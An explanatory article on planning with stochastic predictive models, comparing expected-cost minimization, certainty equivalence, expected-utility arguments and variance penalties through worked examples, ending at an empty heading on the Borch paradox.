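# Risk-neutral and risk-sensitive planning with stochastic predictive models: expected cost, variance penalties and conditional value-at-risk

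## Planning with a model that predicts a distribution of outcomes

Risk-sensitive planning, a part of control theory and operations research, deals with choosing actions when a model predicts their consequences only as probabilities and more than the average consequence matters. For example, a reservoir operator who opens a valve does not know how much rain will fall, and a driverless car that changes lane has no certain forecast of the car behind it. A model can still assign each available action a distribution of possible costs. The planner, which may be a program or a person, then reduces each distribution to one number and takes the action with the smallest. Different ways of reducing the distributions can lead to different actions from the same predictions. By far the most common is to use expected cost, the probability-weighted average. The main alternatives penalize spread, give large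 costs disproportionate weight, or average only the worst cases.

"Cost" here means any quantity that is better when smaller, such as money, fuel, delay or distance from a target. Much of the machine-learning literature instead maximizes reward, which is cost with its sign reversed.

### The model and the total cost

A stochastic predictive model gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and action. Control engineers usually write it as an equation:

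x′ = f(x, u, w)

Here x is the current state (such as the water levels in a network of tanks), u is the action, w is a random disturbance that the planner cannot choose, and x′ is the state one step later. The function f is fixed, so all the uncertainty enters through w, and the distribution of w determines the distribution of x′ for a given x and u. *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of control methods by Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), leaves out the disturbance and defines the model directly as a map from states and actions to distributions over next states. The two forms are interchangeable. Wang and Chapman (2021) explain in *Risk-averse autonomous systems* that the probability of the next state landing in some region is the probability of all the disturbances that send the system there. They also assume that disturbances at different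 times are independent, so the current state contains all the past information relevant to the system's future motion. Some planners have no formula for f, only a simulator from which they can draw samples.

Applying the model repeatedly produces a trajectory, one possible sequence of states and actions over the planning horizon of N steps. Each step of a trajectory incurs a stage cost, which may depend on the state and the action, and the final state incurs a terminal cost. Their sum is the total cost:

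Z = c₀(x₀, u₀) + c₁(x₁, u₁) + … + c_N(x_N)

In Wang and Chapman's example of blood cancer treatment, the stage cost might be the drug dose, and the terminal cost might be the gap between the patient's blood counts and the healthy range at the end of the cycle. Z is a random variable until the actions are carried out, because the disturbances have not yet occurred. If a planner simulates the same plan a thousand times with new noise each time, the histogram of the resulting values of Z approximates the distribution of Z under that plan.

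### The planning loop

Model predictive control (MPC), also called receding-horizon control, puts such a model to work in a loop. With a stochastic model, one pass runs as follows:

1. The controller measures the current state.
2. It takes candidate plans for the next N steps and uses the model to predict the distribution of Z under each.
3. It scores every distribution and selects the plan with the lowest score.
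4. It carries out the first action of that plan and discards the rest.
5. It measures the state that has actually resulted, moves the horizon forward by one step and starts again.

The horizon has to be finite because longer plans take longer to optimize, and the terminal cost represents the costs incurred after the plan ends. Reiter and colleagues point out that a good approximation of those later costs allows a shorter horizon.

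They also describe the most common version of MPC as using a deterministic model. Every plan then has a single predicted cost, and the third step compares these costs. The controller's designer has to decide what "lowest score" means only when the model predicts distributions.

### Ranking distributions

Five hypothetical plans are enough to show the difficulty. Their costs are all in the same units, and a negative cost is a gain.

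| Plan | Likelier cost | Rarer cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (98%) | 104 (2%) |
| B | 10 (100%) | none |
| C | 10 (80%) | 0 (20%) |
| D | 8 (98%) | −92 (2%) |
| E | 4 (95%) | 44 (5%) |

Plan A has a lower cost than plan B in 98 cases out of 100, but more than ten times B's cost in the other two. The two distributions alone don't determine which plan is better. In 2 cases out of 100, plan A's cost is 100 above its usual value and plan D's is 100 below, so a criterion that measures only the size of a deviation treats a large loss and an equally large gain alike. Plan E has the same usual cost as A, but its bad outcome is milder and more frequent.

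To rank the five, the planner needs a risk functional, which is a rule that turns a distribution of costs into one number to be minimized. Expected cost and the largest possible cost are both examples. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, stress that any framework that assigns costs to outcomes must use a risk functional, even if the designer chooses it by default. They imagine an agency that certifies robots and requires a deposit from the owner before the robot may operate. The size of the deposit is the risk of the robot's task. A risk-neutral agency asks for the expected cost, and an extremely cautious one asks for the worst possible cost. They argue that two tasks with the same distribution of costs should require the same deposit, which implies that a table of distributions contains all the information a planner needs.

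Neither minimising expected cost nor guarding against the worst case suits every machine. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that a passenger would be reassured to hear that a driverless car does not crash on average, and they observe that a car whose aim was never to crash would never leave the garage. They also warn that keeping expected cost and assigning a larger cost to crashes can turn into "cost function hacking", in which careless adjustments lead to irrational behaviour. The warning is fair, but adjusting the cost is not sharply distinct from adopting a risk-averse criterion, since the exponential criterion, an established one, itself starts from the expectation of a transformed cost.

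*DR2-MPPI* (2026) describes a controller that simulates many candidate trajectories for a robot moving among obstacles. For each predicted position, it computes the conditional value-at-risk of the loss from an obstacle, which is the average loss in the worst fraction of cases. It penalizes a trajectory wherever this value exceeds a threshold, so trajectories with larger violations have less weight in the average that determines the next control. The controller applies this risk measure only to uncertainty about where the obstacles will be. A designer therefore has to choose which uncertainty to treat cautiously, as well as how cautiously to treat it.

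### A one-step control problem

The five plans have fixed distributions, whereas a controller usually shapes the distribution by degrees, through an action that can take any value. The simplest problem with this feature has one step:

x₁ = x₀ + u + w, with cost Z = u² + x₁²

The system starts at a known position x₀, the planner chooses a push u, and noise w with mean zero and variance σ² (its average squared size) displaces the result. The cost adds the effort of the push to the squared distance from zero at which the system ends up. Smith and Chapman (2021), in *On Exponential Utility and Conditional Value-at-Risk as Risk-Averse Performance Criteria*, use the case x₀ = 0 as a teaching example. Multiplying out the square gives

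Z = u² + (x₀ + u)² + 2(x₀ + u)w + w²

The action u appears in the first two terms, which are deterministic, and multiplies the noise in the third. Changing u therefore shifts the distribution of Z and also widens or narrows it.

Suppose x₀ = 10. The total cost is 100 + w² with u = −10 and 100 + 20w + w² with u = 0. Because the noise w has mean zero, both actions have the same expected cost, 100 + σ². But for any symmetric noise, the cost distribution is wider with u = 0, and far wider when the noise is small. Smith and Chapman point out that minimizing the expectation treats all distributions with the same mean as equivalent.

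### Open-loop plans and policies

With a one-step horizon, the planner chooses a single action before the noise occurs. Over a longer horizon, a plan can be either an open-loop plan or a feedback policy. An open-loop plan is a fixed sequence of actions, chosen at the start and carried out whatever happens. A feedback policy assigns an action to each state (and time), so later actions depend on the effects of earlier disturbances.

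There are far more policies than sequences. In *The Dynamic Programming Algorithm*, Atanasov counts 10⁴ open-loop plans and 10³¹ policies for a small problem with ten states, ten actions and four steps. For expected cost, dynamic programming finds the best policy after only 310 evaluations by working backwards from the last step and storing the best action for each state.

A two-game chess match shows how much a planner can gain by choosing each action after seeing earlier outcomes. A weak player can play timidly, which draws with probability 0.9 and otherwise loses, or boldly, which wins with probability 0.45 and otherwise loses. If the match is level after two games, a single bold game decides it. The best policy is to play timidly only when ahead. Cut the Knot's *Right Strategy for a Weaker Player* gives this policy a probability of about 0.537 of winning the match, which makes the weaker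 player the favourite. A player who fixes the style of both games in advance wins with probability at most about 0.425.

Feedback also changes the predicted spread of outcomes, which matters for criteria that penalize spread. If the one-step system runs for N steps with independent noise, the disturbances accumulate under a fixed action sequence, and the variance of the final position is Nσ². Under the policy u = −x, each action cancels the displacement left by the previous disturbance, so the variance stays at σ² for any N. Reiter and colleagues warn that open-loop formulations can give unrealistically conservative predictions because they leave out the corrections that the controller will make. A risk-averse planner that scores open-loop plans may therefore accept worse average performance to avoid dangers that later feedback would have removed.

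A planner has several remedies short of searching over every policy. It can build a tree of disturbance scenarios and choose a separate action at each branch, or it can consider only simple rules, such as a correction proportional to the deviation from a nominal path. *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees* (Bartos, Didier and colleagues, 2025) uses such rules for linear systems with Gaussian noise. Its controller optimizes the correction rule at every time step instead of fixing it beforehand, which improves performance and reduces conservatism. *Bayesian Risk-averse Model Predictive Control with Consistency and Stability Guarantees* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) also plans with feedback rules. It defines the plan as a list of N rules, one for each step, and applies the risk functional to the cost that those rules produce.

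Many controllers nevertheless plan open-loop and rely on replanning for feedback. One method in the energy-management benchmark *EMSx* (2020) plans up to 96 steps ahead, weighting several scenarios by their probabilities and choosing a single action sequence for all of them. It applies the first action and later replans. Each plan is a fixed sequence, but the controller as a whole is a policy because it assigns an action to every state it meets. The distribution of Z that the controller predicts when planning is therefore not, in general, the distribution of the costs it incurs.

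### Three approaches and their history

Wang and Chapman sort the literature on autonomous systems into three overlapping paradigms, according to how each summarizes an uncertain outcome.

The worst-case paradigm summarizes the possible outcomes by the most harmful one. It typically assumes that disturbances lie within known bounds and treats them as if an adversary chose the most damaging values, so it needs no probabilities. Dimitri Bertsekas and Ian Rhodes were working on this kind of control in 1971, and Wang and Chapman credit the approach with tremendous success in aerospace. It suits problems in which engineers are fairly confident of the bounds, the bounds do not shift unexpectedly, and the resulting policy is not too cautious to use.

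Risk-neutral methods summarize the outcome by its expected value. Wang and Chapman also include methods that minimize the probability of a harmful event, such as a sewer overflow, because a probability is the expected value of a variable that equals one when the event happens and zero when it does not. Minimizing that probability takes into account how often the sewer overflows, but not how much water escapes.

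The risk-averse paradigm lies between these two. A risk-averse planner accepts a higher expected cost in return for less spread or less severe outcomes in the bad tail. The idea comes from economics. Daniel Bernoulli studied in 1738 how people may value the same outcome differently, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed expected utility in 1944, and Harry Markowitz weighed mean against variance in investment portfolios in the 1950s. Control theorists took up the subject in the early 1970s with the exponential criterion. Ronald Howard and James Matheson applied it to systems with finitely many states in 1972, and David Jacobson applied it to linear systems with quadratic costs a year later. Conditional value-at-risk took its modern form in finance and operations research in the early 2000s, then spread to control. Interest in nested risk measures, which apply a risk functional at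 each step instead of once to the total cost, has grown since about 2010.

In their 2022 survey, Wang and Chapman found that the exponential criterion was still the most common risk functional in research on autonomous systems, followed by conditional value-at-risk. They also found that researchers understood little about which functional is more useful for a given application, and called for more experiments comparing them on different systems.

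## Minimizing expected cost

The risk-neutral criterion scores each plan by its expected cost, E[Z], and the planner chooses the plan with the lowest score. The calculation for the five plans in the previous section is as follows.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 × 4 + 0.02 × 104 | 6 |
| B | 1 × 10 | 10 |
| C | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 8 |
| D | 0.98 × 8 + 0.02 × (−92) | 6 |
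| E | 0.95 × 4 + 0.05 × 44 | 6 |

A risk-neutral planner is indifferent between A, D and E, although their rare outcomes are very different. If A's rare cost fell from 104 to 103, the planner would strictly prefer A to D and E. It ranks B, the only plan with no uncertainty, last.

Majumdar and Pavone complain that roboticists rarely give any reason for minimizing expected cost other than mathematical convenience, but they do accept the criterion when the costs are known to have no long tail. The one-step problem shows why it is so convenient.

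### The one-step problem

In the one-step problem, with x₁ = x₀ + u + w and Z = u² + x₁², averaging over the noise leaves

E[Z] = u² + (x₀ + u)² + σ²

The derivative of the expected cost with respect to u is 2u + 2(x₀ + u), which is zero at u = −x₀/2. From x₀ = 10, the best push is −5, with an expected cost of 50 + σ². No action changes the variance term σ², so the best push is the same whether σ² is 0 or 1,000.

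With this push, the cost is 50 + 10w + w². A slightly harder push of −6 gives 52 + 8w + w², which has a higher mean but varies less with the noise. A risk-averse planner might accept the higher mean to reduce the variation, but a risk-neutral planner never would, however large the noise.

### Spread in the state and spread in the cost

It is easy to conclude from the formula that a quadratic cost makes the planner risk-averse. For any random state x,

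E[x²] = (E[x])² + Var[x]

A quadratic state cost therefore penalizes spread in the state, and a risk-neutral planner will accept increases in other cost terms to reduce that spread where it can. The feedback rule of the previous section holds the variance of the final position at σ² instead of Nσ², and the expected cost reflects the full reduction.

The planner is still neutral about spread in the cost. Suppose one plan leaves the system at +3 or −3 with equal probability, and another leaves it at 0 with probability 91% and at +10 or −10 with probability 4.5% each. The final position has mean 0 and variance 9 under both plans, so both have an expected squared distance of 9. But the first plan always costs 9, while the second costs either 0 or 100.

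Whether a planner is risk-averse therefore depends on the quantity whose spread is considered. A planner that minimizes expected squared distance is averse to spread in distance but neutral about spread in squared distance. Majumdar and Pavone avoid this ambiguity by requiring costs to be expressed in money. They contrast these with the quadratic costs of linear control, which they describe as more abstract and subjective.

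### Dynamic programming and the tower property

Over several steps, the planner has to search among feedback policies. Dynamic programming makes the search manageable for expected cost because of the tower property of expectation:

E[Z] = E[ E[Z | x₁] ]

In words, the average over all trajectories equals the average, over the possible next states, of the average cost given each next state. Let J_t(x) be the lowest expected cost from time t onwards, starting in state x. At the end of the horizon, J_N(x) = c_N(x). Working backwards, the planner computes

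J_t(x) = min over u of { c_t(x, u) + E[ J_{t+1}(f(x, u, w)) ] }

and stores the minimizing u for each state and time.

This recursion depends on the past only through the current state. By time t, the costs already incurred add up to a fixed number, and adding it to the expected cost of every continuation does not change their order. A planner that has accumulated a cost of 3 therefore makes the same choice from a given state as one that has accumulated 50. Earlier states are also irrelevant because the disturbances are independent. Finally, lowering the expected cost that follows any one next state can only lower the overall average, so the planner can optimize the continuation from each state separately. Most risk-averse criteria lack at least one of these properties when applied to the total cost, so ordinary dynamic programming fails for them.

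A two-step version of the example, with cost u₀² + u₁² + x₂², shows the recursion at work. The last step is the one-step problem again, so the best final push is −x₁/2 and J₁(x) = x²/2 + σ². Substituting this into the first step gives the expression

u₀² + (x₀ + u₀)²/2 + (3/2)σ²

and its minimum lies at u₀ = −x₀/3. From x₀ = 10, the planner pushes by −3.33, measures where the system has landed, and then pushes by minus half of that position. A planner that solved the problem afresh after the first step, with one step remaining, would arrive at the same rule.

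### Certainty equivalence

The best action does not depend on σ² in either example. The planner would obtain the same rule by replacing the noise with its mean and solving the resulting deterministic problem. Control theorists call this property certainty equivalence. The classical conditions for it are linear dynamics, quadratic costs and independent noise (Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024, *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty*).

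Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, explain why these conditions suffice. If J_{t+1} is a quadratic function, substituting the noisy next state gives terms linear in the noise, which average to zero, and a term quadratic in the noise, which depends on neither the state nor the action. The best action is then a linear function of the state, which makes J_t quadratic too. The same argument, which does not require Gaussian noise, then applies one step earlier.

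The property applies to policies, which can choose each action after measuring the current state. The deterministic two-step plan from x₀ = 10 consists of two pushes of −3.33. Carrying out both regardless of the noise has an expected cost of 33.3 + 2σ², while measuring x₁ and adjusting the second push reduces it to 33.3 + 1.5σ². The deterministic calculation gives the right first action but underestimates the expected cost, predicting 33.3.

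If the controller cannot measure the state exactly, it applies the same policy to its best estimate of the state. *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to nonlinear systems, where it is no longer optimal, and bounds the resulting loss for smooth costs and dynamics. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2019) uses "certainty equivalence" differently, to mean fitting a model to data and then treating the fitted model as the truth, which ignores model error rather than noise.

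Certainty equivalence fails under nonlinear dynamics, but the resulting loss is often small. For smooth problems without constraints, Messerer and colleagues prove that ignoring noise of size σ shifts the action by order σ² and raises the expected cost by only order σ⁴. Expected cost is flat near its minimum, so a small error in the action raises it roughly in proportion to the square of the error. They checked the result on an unstable system with a penalty for falling below a lower limit. The relation held for small noise but broke down at σ of about 0.1 for starting states farther from the target, because the penalty had begun to influence the solution. They infer that planners that account for uncertainty can do much better than deterministic ones only when disturbances are large or constraints are present. This result concerns expected cost and does not justify ignoring noise in risk-averse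 planning.

Hard constraints can break certainty equivalence. Chuang and colleagues require the constraints to hold for every possible disturbance and replace the disturbance with its mean only in the cost. Certainty equivalence still holds for a single step. Over a longer horizon, J_t is piecewise quadratic and noise can move the state from one piece to another, so averaging over the noise adds more than a constant. Chuang and colleagues give an algorithm that finds regions of the state space where certainty equivalence still holds. For the heating and cooling of a building with radiant slabs, the property held across the entire operating range.

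The property also fails when the action affects the noise. Suppose that a motor's error grows with its force, so that x₁ = x₀ + u + uw. The expected cost becomes

E[Z] = u² + (x₀ + u)² + σ²u²

and the best push is −x₀/(2 + σ²). With x₀ = 10 and σ² = 2, the planner should push by −2.5, for an expected cost of 75. The certainty-equivalent push of −5 has an expected cost of 100. The smaller push looks cautious, but it involves no risk aversion: noise here raises the average cost, and the planner is minimizing the average. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) deals with a related case, in which the action affects what the controller can observe. An action may then be worth taking for the information it brings, and a controller that treats its present estimate as certain gives that information no value.

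### The argument from repetition

There are reasons beyond convenience to minimize expected cost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* divides the arguments for maximizing expected utility into long-run arguments and representation theorems, and both also apply to cost.

The long-run argument for minimizing expected cost is that, by the law of large numbers, the average cost over many independent repetitions approaches the expected cost. Over 100 runs, plan A costs more in total than plan B only if the large cost occurs at least seven times. The probability of this is about 0.4%, compared with a 2% probability that A costs more in a single run. As the number of runs grows, the probability that A costs more in total approaches zero.

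In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson accepted the law of large numbers but rejected the common inference that an insurer reduces its risk by insuring more ships. The average becomes more predictable, but the total does not. Plan A's cost has a standard deviation of 14 for one run. Over 100 runs, the standard deviation of the average falls to 1.4, but that of the total, which the operator bears, rises to 140. Samuelson considered it a fallacy to refuse a favourable bet yet accept a long series of such bets. Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, disagreed. According to Whelan's (2024) summary of the dispute in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, Ross and others found expected-utility maximizers who reject a single gamble but accept it if it is repeated enough times. Repetition can therefore make a risk worth taking, but this does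 not justify risk neutrality when the risk is taken only once.

Irreversible losses weaken the argument further. If plan A's large cost includes losing the operator's only robot, the robot has a 13% chance of surviving 100 runs, and the later runs that were supposed to compensate for the loss may never happen. The costs may also not be independent. If 100 robots share a software fault and all fail in the same storm, their average cost has the same distribution as the cost of one robot.

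A defender of minimizing expected cost might answer that even a one-off decision is one of many unrelated risks an operator bears. Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2019) prove a version of this idea in *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*. In terms of cost, whenever one plan has a lower expected cost than another, adding some independent background risk to both makes the first plan's total cost no more likely than the second's to exceed any threshold, and less likely to exceed some. Anyone who prefers lower costs should then choose the first plan, whatever their attitude to risk. For a bet that wins $12 or loses $10 with equal probability, a background risk with a standard deviation of $3,525 is enough to make accepting the bet better in this sense. But the background risk must have heavy tails, and the example compares a bet of a few dollars with risks such as unemployment or a fall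 in house prices. The result gives little support for minimizing expected cost when the possible loss is larger than everything else the operator has at stake.

Pomatto and colleagues also show that expectation is the only criterion that respects this kind of dominance, is additive across independent risks and scores a sure cost of 1 as 1. Additivity would suit an operator who assesses each robot separately and sums the scores. But the theorem assumes that the criterion gives a finite score to every distribution whose moments are all finite. The exponential criterion is infinite for some of these distributions, but for bounded costs it is finite and also additive across independent risks.

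### The argument from expected utility

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem makes no appeal to repetition. It concerns preferences between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and it assumes four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the decision-maker prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
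- Continuity: if M ranks between L and N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M in the same proportion with a third lottery N does not change which of them is better.

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) defends the independence axiom with the example of a coin that has landed but remains covered. The decision-maker chooses a lottery, which they receive if the coin shows tails, but if it shows heads they receive N regardless of their choice. Since the choice matters only on tails, they should choose the same lottery as they would if there were no coin.

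Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, such that the preferred of two lotteries always has the higher expected utility. Negative utility measures how bad an outcome is, so if cost is negative utility, the axioms require minimizing expected cost.

The numbers are derived from choices under risk, so they already reflect the decision-maker's attitude to it. Suppose an operator would accept a gamble between costs of 4 and 104 in place of a certain cost of 10 only if the chance of 104 were at most 1%. On a scale where 4 has badness 0 and 104 has badness 1, a cost of 10 has badness 0.01. Plan A has an expected badness of 0.02 and plan B of 0.01, so this operator prefers B even though A has the lower expected cost. This preference violates no axiom. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that expectation is the right objective only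 if the quantity being maximized is a utility in this sense.

The axiomatic defence handles one-off and irreversible losses better than the argument from repetition, because it applies to a single choice and can treat a whole trajectory as the outcome, including everything that an early loss rules out. Its weak points are its axioms. Continuity, for example, implies that a small enough chance of catastrophe is worth accepting for a minor saving. Some people deny this, although people who drive to the shops seem to accept a small risk of death for a minor convenience.

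Safety limits are common in engineering, but they can violate independence. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows this for a goal with a limit on a second expected cost. Suppose a water authority rejects any plan with an expected overflow above 1 unit and chooses the cheapest of the rest. It prefers an expensive plan with an expected overflow of 1 to a cheap plan with an expected overflow of 2. If each plan has a 50% chance of being replaced by a third plan that never overflows, both options meet the limit, so the authority now prefers the one containing the cheap plan. Expected utility remains the prevailing theory among philosophers, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on its rivals, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), counts risk aversion among four major challenges to it.

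### Risk aversion inside the cost function

If the axioms are accepted, risk-averse criteria are in principle unnecessary. When a large loss is worse than its physical size suggests, the designer can give it a larger cost and still minimize expected cost. Suitable costs exist by the theorem.

Engineers, however, usually specify costs as physical quantities. In one of Wang and Chapman's examples, the stage cost is the volume of water that overflows, and nobody has established that twice the volume is exactly twice as bad. Even designers who assign numbers to harm can be far off. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) calculated, for each of several published reward functions for driverless cars, the collision rate at which driving and safely refusing to move have equal expected reward. Even by the most risk-averse function, driving would be acceptable at 2,000 times the estimated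 collision rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Safety standards offer designers little help because, according to *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they do not define safety in a form that a reward or objective function can use.

These findings show that specified costs are often poor utilities. Changing the risk functional would not necessarily fix this, because a risk-averse criterion can also penalize a crash too little if its specified cost is far too small.

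Planners add up costs over time, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem only assigns a number to each whole trajectory. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that an extra axiom, additivity, is needed to write that number as a sum of contributions from each step. A designer who is averse to a large total cost cannot in general express this by adjusting each stage cost separately. For example, squaring each stage cost gives 50 for two steps that cost 5 each and 100 for a single step that costs 10, although the totals are equal. To penalize a large total, the planner must either track the cost accumulated so far or apply a risk-averse criterion to the distribution of Z.

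## Penalizing variance

A planner that wants to avoid a rare large cost, such as plan A's, needs a criterion that responds to spread as well as to the average. The simplest one adds a multiple of the variance to the expected cost:

E[Z] + λ·Var[Z], with λ > 0

The variance is the average squared distance of the total cost from its mean, E[(Z − E[Z])²]. The weight λ is the increase in expected cost that the planner will accept to remove one unit of variance. Variance has squared units, so the right λ depends on the unit of cost. An operator who switches from pounds to pence must divide λ by 100 to keep the same preferences.

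The idea comes from Harry Markowitz's 1952 work on investment portfolios. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean-Variance and Expected Utility*, explain that his method represents each portfolio by the mean and standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of its return. An investor can discard a portfolio if another has a higher mean and a lower standard deviation. The rest form the "efficient frontier", and the investor's aversion to risk determines which of them to hold.

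Unlike Markowitz's investor, who makes one decision, a controller makes many. In 1989, Filar, Kallenberg and Lee penalized variance in Markov decision processes, the standard model of a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend on the action. According to *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025), they optimized over the frequency of each action in each state. For expected cost alone, this is a linear program, but the variance penalty makes it non-convex, so a method that improves a policy in small steps can get stuck at a suboptimal one.

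### The one-step problem

In the one-step problem, x₁ = x₀ + u + w and

Z = u² + (x₀ + u)² + 2(x₀ + u)w + w²

Only the last two terms are random, so

Var[Z] = 4σ²(x₀ + u)² + 4μ₃(x₀ + u) + Var[w²]

Here μ₃ = E[w³] is the noise's third central moment. It is zero for symmetric noise and negative when the largest displacements tend to be negative. Setting the derivative of E[Z] + λ·Var[Z] to zero gives the best action:

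u(2 + 4λσ²) = −x₀(1 + 4λσ²) − 2λμ₃

With λ = 0, this is the risk-neutral push of −x₀/2. With symmetric noise, the push grows from half the distance to the target towards the whole distance as λσ² increases. From x₀ = 10 with σ² = 1, it is −5 for λ = 0, −6 for λ = 1/8 and −6.67 for λ = 1/4. Risk aversion makes the control more forceful here because the noise enters the cost multiplied by the remaining distance, x₀ + u, so aiming closer to the target reduces the effect of the noise on the cost. Certainty equivalence fails because the action depends on σ².

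If the system starts at the target, symmetric noise gives the planner no reason to move it. With x₀ = 0, only skew matters:

u = −λμ₃/(1 + 2λσ²)

In Smith and Chapman's teaching example, the noise has a variance of 1 and a skewness of −0.5, so μ₃ = −0.5. The planner moves the system slightly in the positive direction so that a large negative displacement leaves it nearer to zero. The best action is 0.17 for λ = 1 and approaches 0.25 as λ grows. This agrees with Smith and Chapman, who find a trade-off between mean and variance for actions between 0 and 0.25. Increasing the action from 0 to 0.25 raises the expected cost by 0.125 and lowers the variance by 0.25, and increasing it further raises both.

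### Total cost, cost per step and state

The term "variance penalty" can refer to a penalty on the variance of the total cost, of the cost of each step, or of the state. These penalties can lead to different actions.

The variance of the total cost is the hardest to control over several steps. It splits into two parts:

Var[Z] = E[ Var[Z | x₁] ] + Var[ E[Z | x₁] ]

The first part is an average over next states, like the expected cost. The second measures how much the expected cost varies between next states. Lowering the expected cost from a state where it is already low can increase this variation, so the planner cannot optimize the continuation from each state separately. Smith and Chapman point out that dynamic programming on the original state space therefore cannot solve the problem in general. The same property can make a planner abandon its own plan when it re-plans. In *The variance-penalized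 stochastic shortest path problem*, Piribauer, Sankur and Baier (2022) study systems that accumulate non-negative gains until they reach a target state. They prove that an optimal policy has to remember the total accumulated so far, up to some bound. They also prove that deciding whether any policy achieves a given score is EXPTIME-hard, so no algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

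The variance per step measures how far the cost of each step lies from the long-run average cost of a step. *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes this measure to Filar, Kallenberg and Lee. Two hypothetical machines show how far it can depart from the variance of the total:

- One machine's costs alternate between 0 and 10 on a fixed schedule. Its total cost is certain, but its variance per step is 25.
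- The other machine's cost depends on a coin toss at the start, which sets the cost of all 100 steps at either 4 or 6. Its variance per step is only 1, but its total is 400 or 600, with a variance of 10,000.

Over N steps, the variance of the total is at most N² times the variance per step, and the second machine reaches this limit. A penalty on the variance per step therefore restrains the variance of the total, but it also penalizes fluctuations that the operator can foresee. Operators sometimes want this. *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Combined Metrics of Mean and Variance* (2020) gives as examples steady output in a power grid and fair waiting times in a service system.

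It is also easier to optimize. *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration* in effect fixes a guess y for the average cost and adds λ(c − y)² to the cost c of each step. This leaves a risk-neutral problem that any standard algorithm can solve. The planner then updates y to the new policy's average cost and repeats.

Tsiamis, Kalogerias and colleagues (2020), in *Risk-Constrained Linear-Quadratic Regulators*, limit a third quantity, the "predictive variance" of the state cost. This is the expected sum, over all steps, of the squared difference between the state cost and what the controller could have predicted one step earlier. For linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the constraint has the same effect as changing the quadratic cost of the state, so ordinary dynamic programming still works. The controller acts more strongly in directions where the noise and the state cost are both large, and it adds a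 constant offset against the skew. With a single step, it reduces to the formula for u above. The method needs only a finite fourth moment of the noise, so it can handle many heavy-tailed disturbances. Tsiamis (2021), in *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints*, extends it to systems whose state the controller can only estimate.

Their example is a flying robot that moves along a line and is occasionally hit by a gust of wind. Suppose a gust of 10 arrives in one step out of ten and the cost is the squared displacement from zero. The risk-neutral controller cancels the average gust, which is 1. The robot then ends the step at −1 in nine cases out of ten and at 9 in the tenth, for an expected cost of 9. The most risk-averse controller in the family pushes against the wind hard enough that the robot ends at −5 without a gust and at 5 with one. The cost is then 25 in every case, so its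 variance is zero, but the expected cost is nearly three times as high.

Patel and Chapman (2026), in *Risk-Aware Control of Systems with Quasi-Cone-Bounded Nonlinearities*, penalize the spread of the next state. This has no effect in the one-step problem, because the variance of x₁ is σ² whatever the planner does, but it matters when the noise grows with the state or the action. For the motor in the previous section, with x₁ = x₀ + u + uw, adding Var[x₁] to the expected cost changes the best push from −2.5 to −1.67. The control becomes gentler, whereas penalizing the spread of the cost made the earlier control more forceful. Patel and Chapman derive an explicit, though suboptimal, controller for nonlinear systems that deviate from a linear model by a limited amount.

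### Plans that are cheaper in every case

So far the penalty on total cost has behaved sensibly, but it does worse with the five plans.

| Plan | Expected cost | Variance | Score, λ = 0.01 | Score, λ = 0.05 | Score, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 196 | 7.96 | 15.8 | 45.2 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 16 | 8.16 | 8.8 | 11.2 |
| D | 6 | 196 | 7.96 | 15.8 | 45.2 |
| E | 6 | 76 | 6.76 | 9.8 | 21.2 |

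The planner chooses E for λ below 1/30, C for λ between 1/30 and 1/8, and B for any larger λ. Plans A and D have the same score at every λ, because squaring the deviations removes the difference between A's rare loss and D's rare gain.

The planner never takes D. Once λ exceeds about 0.02, it ranks D below B, although D costs at most 8 and B always costs 10. Its eventual switch from C to B is a similar mistake, because C never costs more than 10 and costs nothing in one case out of five. The variance penalty is therefore not monotone, meaning that it can score a plan worse than another that costs at least as much in every case.

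To see where it fails, take an outcome that has probability p and cost z, and raise its cost by a small amount ε. The score changes by approximately

pε·[1 + 2λ(z − E[Z])]

The bracket is negative when z is more than 1/(2λ) below the mean, so raising the cost of such an outcome improves the score. At λ = 0.05, this applies to any outcome more than 10 below the mean, and D's gain is 98 below. If D had no chance of the gain and always cost 8, its score would improve from 15.8 to 8.

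Over several steps, the same flaw leads a planner to waste opportunities. Piribauer and colleagues show that once the accumulated gains pass a certain bound, an optimal policy has to minimize the gains it expects from then on, because further gains would add more to the penalty than they take off the expected cost. Černý (2020), in *Semimartingale Theory of Monotone Mean-Variance Portfolio Allocation*, studies a similar anomaly in investing and works out when taking money out of a portfolio improves the mean-variance efficiency of what is left.

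### The Borch paradox

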